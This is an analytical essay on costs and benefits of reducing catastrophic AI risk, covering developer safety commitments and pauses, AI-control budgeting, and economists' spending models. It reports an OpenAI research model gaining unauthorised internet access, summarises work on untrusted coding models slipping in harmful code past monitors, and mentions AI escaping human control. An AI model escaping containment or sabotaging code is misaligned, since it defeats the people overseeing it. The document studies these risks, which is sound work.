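Koessler and colleagues see early limits as useful partly because they leave less room for excuses. A commitment that lapses when competitors behave badly also loses much of this advantage, because competition is likely to be fiercest when the risks are highest. HSE can let the government handle the similar worry that rail passengers will switch to cars, but no regulator has the power to decide for all the leading AI developers in every country.

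Anthropic still has some commitments that depend on its competitors. They mostly concern "highly capable" models, which cross the threshold for automated research. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. If all the competitors with such models can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its safeguards match or exceed theirs. If a competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to catch up, but it won't necessarily delay.

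None of these commitments requires a delay in the hardest case, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless, though Anthropic says it would still strongly consider pausing. It could probably do so for some time and stay competitive, since it held back Mythos for four months and remained a leading developer. In August it even counted that delay as a benefit. Delaying one release for four months is a much smaller sacrifice than halting indefinitely, so the example doesn't refute the company's argument, but it does show that a company can act alone and remain competitive.

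### OpenAI's pauses and safety cases

OpenAI also stopped some of its work in 2026 without waiting for its competitors. According to an Axios story about OpenAI's plans to rewrite its safety rules, the company announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error, on 18 August. OpenAI also paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It described this second pause in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

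A break-even analysis suggests that even a small reduction in risk would justify a short pause, though the pauses do not show that OpenAI had calculated their benefits. If stopping costs $30 million a day in idle computers and lost progress (an invented figure), an 11-day pause costs $330 million. At a VSL of $14.2 million, the pause breaks even if it lowers the chance of a disaster that kills 10 million people by about 1 in 430,000. An escape from a controlled environment is good evidence that the chance is higher than the company thought, and engineers can use the pause to find out why.

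OpenAI also changed its methods. It now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and uses its strongest models to keep testing whether they can get out. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. These measures will remain useful after the pause, so the pause and the measures together are easier to justify than 11 days of idle computers alone.

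The company has also introduced safety cases, and it requires a review before a model moves from research to internal use and again before release. These reviews have an advantage over a company-wide determination because the reviewers consider a single model and a single step, while they can still refuse.

A safety case differs from Anthropic's cost-benefit test because a company can't make up for a weak argument for safety by adding that the model would cure diseases or that a competitor has released a more dangerous one. But OpenAI's reviewers work for the company that wants to release the model, and their decisions would be more convincing if OpenAI published the standard they apply and the safety cases they reject.

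### Buying safety with a limited budget

Some AI safety researchers assume that a developer will give up a limited amount of usefulness and try to get as much safety as possible for it, rather than meet a strict limit or balance costs and benefits properly. In *AI Control* (2023), Ryan Greenblatt, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues judged ways of using an untrusted coding model by how much useful work each produced and how often the model could slip in deliberately harmful code. Shlegeris's essay *Ten People on the Inside* (2025) contrasts developers who can show that their risk is minimal with developers who worry about the danger but feel they must hurry.

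If measure i removes an amount of risk sᵢ and costs an amount of usefulness uᵢ, the hurried developer chooses the set of measures that

maximises the sum of sᵢ, while the sum of uᵢ stays within the budget B

Suppose there is a 1-in-1,000 chance each year that a developer's AI agents cause a disaster that kills a million people, which amounts to 1,000 expected deaths a year. Suppose also that each 1 percent of the agents' usefulness is worth $100 million a year to the company and its customers. The figures below are invented and allow for overlap between the measures.

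| Measure | Usefulness lost | Yearly cost | Expected deaths averted a year | Cost per death averted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cheap model checks every action | 1% | $100 million | 400 | $250,000 |
| No internet access during training | 2% | $200 million | 200 | $1 million |
| People review suspicious actions | 3% | $300 million | 150 | $2 million |
| Two people approve every sensitive change | 10% | $1 billion | 100 | $10 million |

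A developer willing to lose 3 percent of usefulness would adopt the cheap monitor and cut off internet access, leaving 400 expected deaths a year. No other combination within that limit would leave fewer. Strict balancing at a VSL of $14.2 million would require all four measures, because even the most expensive costs only $10 million per death averted. A risk limit of 1 in 5,000 a year would also require all four, since the first three measures in the table leave a risk of 1 in 4,000.

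The budget implies a price for averting a death, though the developer never has to state it. By refusing to pay for human review, this developer acts as if averting a death were worth less than $2 million, about a seventh of the Department of Transportation's figure. If a competitor's release led the developer to cut the budget to 1 percent, it would restore internet access during training, and the implied price would fall below $1 million.

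The budget model is a more realistic prediction of how companies behave under pressure than strict balancing, and it helps safety researchers decide what to work on. But it is a poor guide to how much a company should spend on safety, because it takes the budget as given. Executives who set the budget first and then point out that they spent it well have not addressed the most important decision, which is how large the budget should be.

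Researchers could still reduce risk within such a budget. If they halved the usefulness lost to each measure, developers could also have people review suspicious actions without exceeding the same 3 percent loss, which would avert another 150 expected deaths a year.

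## Charles Jones's estimate of what to spend against AI extinction risk

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones uses the value of a statistical life (VSL) to argue that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year to reduce this risk is justified under most of the assumptions he considers, even if people place no value on future generations. In the United States, that would be about $300 billion a year.

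Jones starts from the COVID-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of a year's GDP in response to a disease that killed about 0.3 percent of those at risk. Many experts think the danger from AI is at least that large. At a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $10 million, a person would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1 percent chance of death. That is more than a year's GDP per person, or $5,000 a year if spread over 20 years.

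### Deriving the rule

In Jones's model, a person earns y, spends x on reducing the risk and consumes the rest, so c = y − x. Consumption brings satisfaction u(c). At the end of the period, everyone dies with probability δ(x), which falls as x rises. Survivors enjoy the rest of their lives, worth V, which the person discounts by a factor β because it lies in the future. The person chooses x to maximise

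u(c) + [1 − δ(x)] × βV

An extra dollar of spending costs u′(c) in lost satisfaction and lowers the risk by −δ′(x). The best amount is the one at which cost and benefit are equal:

u′(c) = −δ′(x) × βV

This is marginal cost-benefit balancing, applied to extinction. To express it in shares of income, let η be the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. Then −δ′(x) equals η × δ(x) / x, and rearranging gives

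x / c = η × δ(x) × βV / [u′(c) × c]

If s is the share of income spent on safety, the left-hand side is s / (1 − s), the share spent on safety divided by the share consumed. This ratio equals the effectiveness of spending times the risk times the value of remaining life measured in years of consumption.

For a rough lower bound, Jones assumes that 1 percent more spending cuts the risk by 0.01 percent of its size, so η is 0.01. He takes the risk as 1 percent. A $10 million life is worth about 180 times the average American's yearly consumption of $56,000. Multiplying the three gives

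0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

Jones considers these inputs cautious, but 1.8 percent is a lower bound only if he is right about all three. He has no data for η, which also changes with the amount people already spend.

### The optimum in Jones's model

For a fuller answer, Jones needs to specify how spending reduces the risk. He assumes

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

where δ₀ is the risk without any spending, φ is the share of it that money can remove, and α is how quickly money removes it. In the baseline, the risk is 1 percent, it arrives in ten years, and money can remove half of it. Spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of that half, lowering the risk from 1 percent to 0.75 percent.

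The best policy in this baseline is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which leaves a risk of 0.67 percent. Halving the initial risk roughly halves the spending.

| Assumption changed | Best spending, share of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 15.8% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
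| VSL of $5 million | 8.3% |
| Risk arrives in 20 years | 10.2% |
| People also value a future population as large as today's | 29.5% |

Jones then ran the model 10 million times with inputs drawn at random, including an initial risk between 0 and 2 percent. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent of GDP in 65 percent of the runs and zero in 33 percent. When he raised the upper limit on the initial risk to 10 percent, the average rose to 20.7 percent of GDP. A government that does not know which run resembles the real world has to choose one level of spending for all of them, so these averages are not recommendations.

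The best spending is zero when the risk is small or money does little to reduce it. Jones's approximate test is that a country should spend nothing if

ξ × T × W < 1

Here ξ is the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would remove, T is the number of years before the risk arrives, and W is what people would pay to remove all of the removable risk, in years of GDP. In the baseline, W is 0.6, so the result is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, which is above 1, and spending is worthwhile. If the initial risk were 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, the result would be 0.3 and the best amount to spend would be zero. Dividing either ξ or the removable share of the risk by five would also bring the result below 1.

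Jones's January 2025 draft and the March version both give 15.8 percent for the baseline and 8.3 percent for half the risk. He repeated the 8.3 percent figure and the simulation results in slides that August. In the abstract of his published chapter, Jones gives neither figure and claims only that spending at least 1 percent of GDP can be justified in most of the scenarios he considered. In January 2026, his business school quoted him as saying that "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now" (Stanford GSB 2026).

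### Ten years of benefit, one year of cost

The baseline result conflicts with its inputs. According to Jones, people would pay at most 60 percent of one year's GDP to remove all the removable risk. Yet the baseline result is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years, which adds up to 158 percent of one year's GDP and removes only two-thirds of that risk.

The model appears to include ten years of risk reduction but only one year of lost consumption. The test for zero spending has the same problem. Ten years of spending reduces risk more than one year does, but it also costs ten times as much, so T should drop out of the test. Without T, the baseline result is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, and the optimal spending is zero.

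A direct calculation with the VSL gives the same result. Spending a year's GDP costs about $85,000 per person and lowers each person's risk by 0.25 percentage points, which is worth $25,000 at Jones's VSL. Even the first dollars, which reduce the risk most, each buy less than a dollar's worth of risk reduction. The same correction would reduce most of the positive results in his simulations to zero. It would also cut the rough lower bound from 1.8 percent of GDP to 0.18 percent, or about $54 billion a year in the United States.

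The corrected answer is zero because Jones assumed that removing a quarter of the risk would take about $30 trillion. That assumption is a guess, so the result does not show that safety spending is a waste of money. Break-even analysis does not need the assumption. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, calls spending $100 billion, or a third of 1 percent of GDP, easy to justify. At a VSL of $14.2 million, that spending breaks even if it averts about 7,000 expected American deaths. With 340 million Americans at risk, it would have to lower the chance of extinction by about 1 in 48,000.

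In Jones's baseline, $100 billion lowers the chance of extinction by about 1 in 87,000, so the money would have to be nearly twice as effective as he assumed. Early spending could plausibly be that effective, because researchers usually try the most promising ideas first. *Future-proofing*, a New York Times column reprinted by DT Next, cites an estimate that worldwide spending on existential risk from AI was a little over $100 million in 2024. The estimate came from grant databases, so it probably missed much of what companies spend on their own safety staff. But $100 billion is about a thousand times that estimate and would be hard to spend well, and the last billion would surely achieve far less than the first.

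### Whether to run a dangerous AI at all

Jones's spending model assumes that companies will build advanced AI. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), which a journal published in 2024, he asked whether they should. The AI in his first model raises economic growth to 10 percent a year but brings a 1 percent chance of extinction in each year that people use it. They should keep using it until

value of a year of life ÷ yearly consumption = growth rate ÷ yearly risk

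The right-hand side is 10% ÷ 1% = 10. Jones values a year of an American's life at about $250,000, roughly six times consumption per person, so the left-hand side starts at 6. It rises as people get richer, as the VSL does.

How fast it rises depends on the curvature of utility, which economists measure with γ. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of satisfaction, so total satisfaction can grow without limit. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so total satisfaction has a ceiling.

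With γ at 1, people should run the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a 1-in-3 chance of extinction. With γ at 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 percent richer and have accepted a 4 percent chance. If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1 percent, the right-hand side is only 5, and they should not start at all for either value of γ.

Jones's second model replaces the yearly risk of extinction with a one-time risk at the start, and it also allows AI to improve health. The table shows the largest chance of extinction worth accepting.

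| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even infinite wealth is worth only a small risk, because the satisfaction it can bring is limited. But extra years of life are worth having however rich people already are, and halving the yearly death rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent would double life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. Someone who cares only about the chance of dying has no reason to prefer death from cancer to death from AI, so a large cut in cancer risk can justify a large increase in AI risk.

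Economists mostly use values of γ above 1. Jones finds values of 1 or below unappealing because they imply that people should accept any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for infinite consumption. But his formula for γ = 2 implausibly implies that life on less than about $5,700 a year, a seventh of average American consumption, is worse than death. Billions of people live on less than that and plainly don't agree, so the formula cannot be used to decide for the whole world. Jones observes that poorer people would be more willing to gamble on AI than richer people.

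The table also compares only two options, using the AI now and never using it. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to wait until the risk can be lowered. If AI would halve the death rate, each year of delay would lead to extra deaths equal to about 0.5 percent of the population. Waiting a year is worthwhile if safety research in that year lowers the chance of extinction by more than 0.5 percentage points. The true threshold is probably lower, since most people who die in an ordinary year are old, while extinction would also kill the young. A 26.5 percent risk that researchers could halve in five years would not be worth taking today.

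Giving more weight to the future can lower or raise the acceptable risk, depending on how AI affects mortality. Jones tried a much lower discount rate in the case of infinite consumption, with γ at 3. The acceptable risk falls to 0.9 percent if AI has no effect on mortality, because extinction destroys a more valuable future, but rises to 91 percent if AI halves the death rate, because the same future contains many more years of life.

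### Stretching the VSL to extinction

Jones applies the VSL to much larger risks than the ones economists use to derive it. Shulman and Thornley explain in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that the underlying studies often concern changes in risk of about 1 in 10,000. A 1 percent risk is a hundred times larger, and most Americans could not pay $100,000 to avoid it.

Jones's model partly allows for this, because losing each further dollar hurts people more as their consumption falls. But no wage study shows how people would act if safety spending took a sixth of national income. A $100 billion programme avoids this problem because it would cost each American about $290 and break even if it reduced risk by 1 in 48,000, which is well within the range that economists have studied.

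Adding up individual deaths may not capture the loss from extinction. Jones treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10 percent of the population, since each person's chance of dying is the same, but he notes that many people would disagree. The wage studies concern workers who expect their families, friends and country to survive them. If people would pay more to prevent everyone from dying together, the VSL gives a minimum. In *Existential AI risk*, her published discussion of Jones's paper, Chevalier (2025) points out that philosophers do not all agree that extinction is bad, so some would reject even that minimum.

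The probability of extinction is a bigger problem. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. Shulman and Thornley caution that answers to an earlier survey shifted implausibly with small changes in wording. Chevalier, citing Growiec and Prettner's *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), notes that some experts' estimates are as low as the risk from asteroids. NASA puts the chance of an impact that might end civilisation at about 1 in 700,000 a year, or 1 in 70,000 a decade.

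If the risk from AI is 1 percent, spending $100 billion breaks even if it removes one five-hundredth of that risk. If the risk is 1 in 20,000, the spending has to remove about two-fifths of it. If the risk is 1 in 70,000, the spending would not be worth its cost even if it eliminated the risk. Anthropic's estimates for a single kind of biological catastrophe differ by a factor of 400, so a range this wide is unsurprising.

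The effectiveness of spending is even harder to estimate because it depends on what the money buys, which Jones's model doesn't specify. Hiring more researchers, delaying a release and negotiating a treaty would each have a different effect, and a company or government can assess any of these more easily than the average effect of spending trillions of dollars.

### Who would pay

Jones's model has a single representative person who pays for safety and receives the whole benefit. Chevalier observes that Jones does not say who would actually do the spending. National governments are the obvious candidates, but a country that reduces the risk of extinction protects everyone else too, so other countries can free-ride by benefiting without contributing.

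Chevalier uses asteroid defence to show how governments behave in that position. In 2022 NASA changed the path of a harmless asteroid by crashing a spacecraft into it. Chevalier guesses that the American programme has halved a yearly risk of about 2.4 in a million that an asteroid would destroy the United States or a large part of it. Over ten years, that averts about 4,080 expected American deaths. If the programme cost $3 billion, which is a generous estimate, the country paid about $0.75 million per death averted, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones uses for a life ten years from now.

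Europe has spent about half as much per person, and other countries have spent almost nothing. Public opposition doesn't explain this, since only 9 percent of American adults in a 2023 survey that Chevalier cites thought NASA should not work on asteroid defence. She suggests that voters may find it hard to judge whether enough is being spent against a very unlikely disaster, or that they may actually value preventing extinction less than the sum of individual lives.

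The $0.75 million figure is weak evidence for that second explanation. It is the average cost of the deaths averted so far, and someone who values a life at $7.5 million would still buy a programme that averted deaths for a tenth of that. The figure would be stronger evidence only if the government had turned down further measures at a similar cost. Chevalier recognises this limit when she assumes that more spending would be equally effective.

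Free-riding is likely to be worse with AI, because building it brings large and immediate profits. Chevalier warns that if the United States slowed its own development, other countries might take more risk. AI companies also have an incentive to free-ride. Suppose extinction would cost the shareholders of a $1 trillion company their entire investment. A measure that lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 48,000 would reduce their expected losses by about $21 million. A company that counted only those losses would spend no more than that on the measure, even though the lives it protects are worth $100 billion to Americans. Jones suggests taxing the chips that AI companies use and spending the revenue on safety.

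### Fat tails and several catastrophes at once

Jones considers a single catastrophe with one probability, but disasters vary in size. Suppose a disaster that kills a million people has a 1-in-1,000 chance, one that kills 10 million has a 1-in-10,000 chance, and so on. Each tenfold increase in size adds another 1,000 expected deaths. If the sizes had no upper limit, the expected loss would be infinite. Statisticians call such a distribution fat-tailed because the probability of a disaster falls slowly as its size increases.

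Martin Weitzman, an economist at Harvard, applied this idea to climate change in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). He argued that people who have few observations of a system cannot rule out extreme outcomes, so their beliefs should have fat tails even if the system itself does not. Under the usual utility formulas, satisfaction also falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. Together, these assumptions can make the expected loss unbounded, in which case people should give up almost anything today to protect future consumption. Weitzman accepted that some limit on the loss must apply in practice, perhaps a value for civilisation resembling a VSL. But the right amount to spend then depends heavily on that limit, which nobody knows how to set.

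William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who won a Nobel prize for his work on climate change, replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011). He showed that Weitzman's result needs both a sufficiently fat tail and a utility function that allows an unlimited loss of utility. Such a function implies that people would pay an unlimited amount to remove even a tiny chance of losing all consumption, but people don't behave that way about the risk of an asteroid impact. Nordhaus added that society can learn and change course before the worst happens.

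Nordhaus's first reply works for Jones's spending model, which assigns a finite value to the remaining life a person loses by dying. The loss is also limited if it counts only people alive today, as in the ALARP calculation. The reply about learning is less reassuring for AI, because a system that escapes human control might leave no time to change course. Weitzman's point about evidence also still holds when the loss is limited. If most of the expected loss comes from events that have never happened, years of data on smaller accidents will not reveal how large that loss is.

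Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck identified another difficulty in *Averting Catastrophes* (2015). Governments usually assess threats one at a time, but the value of averting one catastrophe depends on what people are doing about the others. Paying to avert one leaves people poorer, so paying to avert a second hurts them more.

Suppose a country faces three separate catastrophes. To avert any one of them on its own, people would give up 20 percent of their consumption permanently, and the cost is 15 percent. Each project passes a cost-benefit test by itself. In Martin and Pindyck's model, benefits add up but costs multiply. With γ at 2, each project has a benefit of 0.25 and a cost of 0.176, and the best set of projects is the one with the largest value of

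(1 + sum of the benefits) ÷ product of (1 + each cost)

This is 1.063 for one project, 1.084 for two and 1.075 for all three. The country should therefore avert only two of the three catastrophes, even though averting the third looked worthwhile.

The effect matters when each project takes a large share of income, as Jones's 15.8 percent would. A government that spent that much on AI would have to reconsider what it could afford to spend on pandemics and nuclear war. If it spent only a fraction of 1 percent of GDP on AI, it could safely assess each threat separately.

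### An ordinary government calculation

Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley make a case for spending that does not require 15 percent of GDP or any concern for people not yet born. They consider a package of US measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. Using published estimates, they calculate about a 1.85 percent chance per decade that one of these catastrophes kills at least five billion people. That gives each American about a 1 percent chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

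They expect the package to cost less than $400 billion over the decade and to lower the chance of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. That reduction would avert about 181,500 expected American deaths, worth $1.27 trillion at a VSL of $7 million. They assume the whole cost comes at the start and the whole benefit ten years later. Discounting by 7 percent a year reduces the benefit to $646 billion, still well above the cost. About $517 billion of that benefit would go to Americans alive today.

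These inputs are cautious, except for the 0.1 percentage points, which Shulman and Thornley support only with a thought experiment. They ask readers to imagine 1,000 worlds that fit the present evidence, and they say the package would plausibly prevent a catastrophe in at least one of them. Given their other figures, the package breaks even if it prevents a catastrophe in about one world in 1,600, and their best estimate is that it would do so in one in 200.

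The package as a whole could be worth its cost even if some parts of it are not. Most of the money would go to preventing pandemics, and no more than $10 billion to AI safety and governance. On the same assumptions, the AI part breaks even if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. That is a small reduction if the risk from AI is anywhere near the assumed 10 percent per century.

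The pandemic measures have firmer support. COVID-19 may have cost the United States $16 trillion, and pandemics that severe occur about once a century. Shulman and Thornley calculate that lowering the yearly chance of another from 1 percent to 0.8 percent would be worth up to $32 billion a year, more than the measures would cost. A government could therefore approve them without estimating the chance of an unprecedented disaster, but AI has no comparable record of large disasters.

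Longtermist philosophers argue that extinction is so bad mainly because it would prevent an enormous number of future lives. Shulman and Thornley also want to protect the long-term future, but they think governments should not base policy on this argument. If future lives count fully, even a tiny reduction in risk justifies almost any sacrifice by people alive today, and voters would reject such a policy. Shulman and Thornley would fund projects that mainly help later generations, such as refuges from which survivors could rebuild, only as far as present voters are willing to pay. This limits spending, but it also means that the interests of future people count only as far as people alive today care about them.

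### RAND's break-even approach

RAND researchers have applied break-even analysis to AI risks more widely. In October 2025, RAND published a report on when preventing, mitigating and responding to AI risks would be worth the cost. *Reality Checking a Major National R&D Investment in AI Trustworthiness, Safety, and Security* (2026) applies the approach to a large public research programme. According to Society Speaks (2026), a public debate website, the paper examines whether the investment could be justified under various plausible assumptions about AI's risks, benefits and costs.

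Such a programme could also prevent smaller accidents. In another RAND publication, *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) expects these to become normal as companies connect AI agents to complicated systems. In earlier RAND scenarios, a single incident costs from millions to billions of dollars. Jackson argues that countries and companies should judge AI by its benefits minus the cost of accidents, and that those best able to withstand accidents could overtake rivals who adopted AI first.

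Suppose a national research programme costs $10 billion a year, and AI accidents short of catastrophe cost the country $200 billion a year. Both figures are invented. The programme pays for itself if it prevents 5 percent of those losses, whatever the chance of extinction. If it prevents only 2 percent, it saves $4 billion, so it must also reduce the risk of extinction by enough to be worth the other $6 billion. At a VSL of $14.2 million, a reduction of about 1 in 800,000 is worth that much, counting only American lives.

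Officials could check the first part of that calculation against insurance claims and incident reports within a few years. They would still have to guess the second part, but they would know how much of the decision depended on it. If accidents turned out to cost $20 billion a year instead of $200 billion, preventing 2 percent of them would save only $0.4 billion, and nearly the whole case for the programme would depend on that guess.
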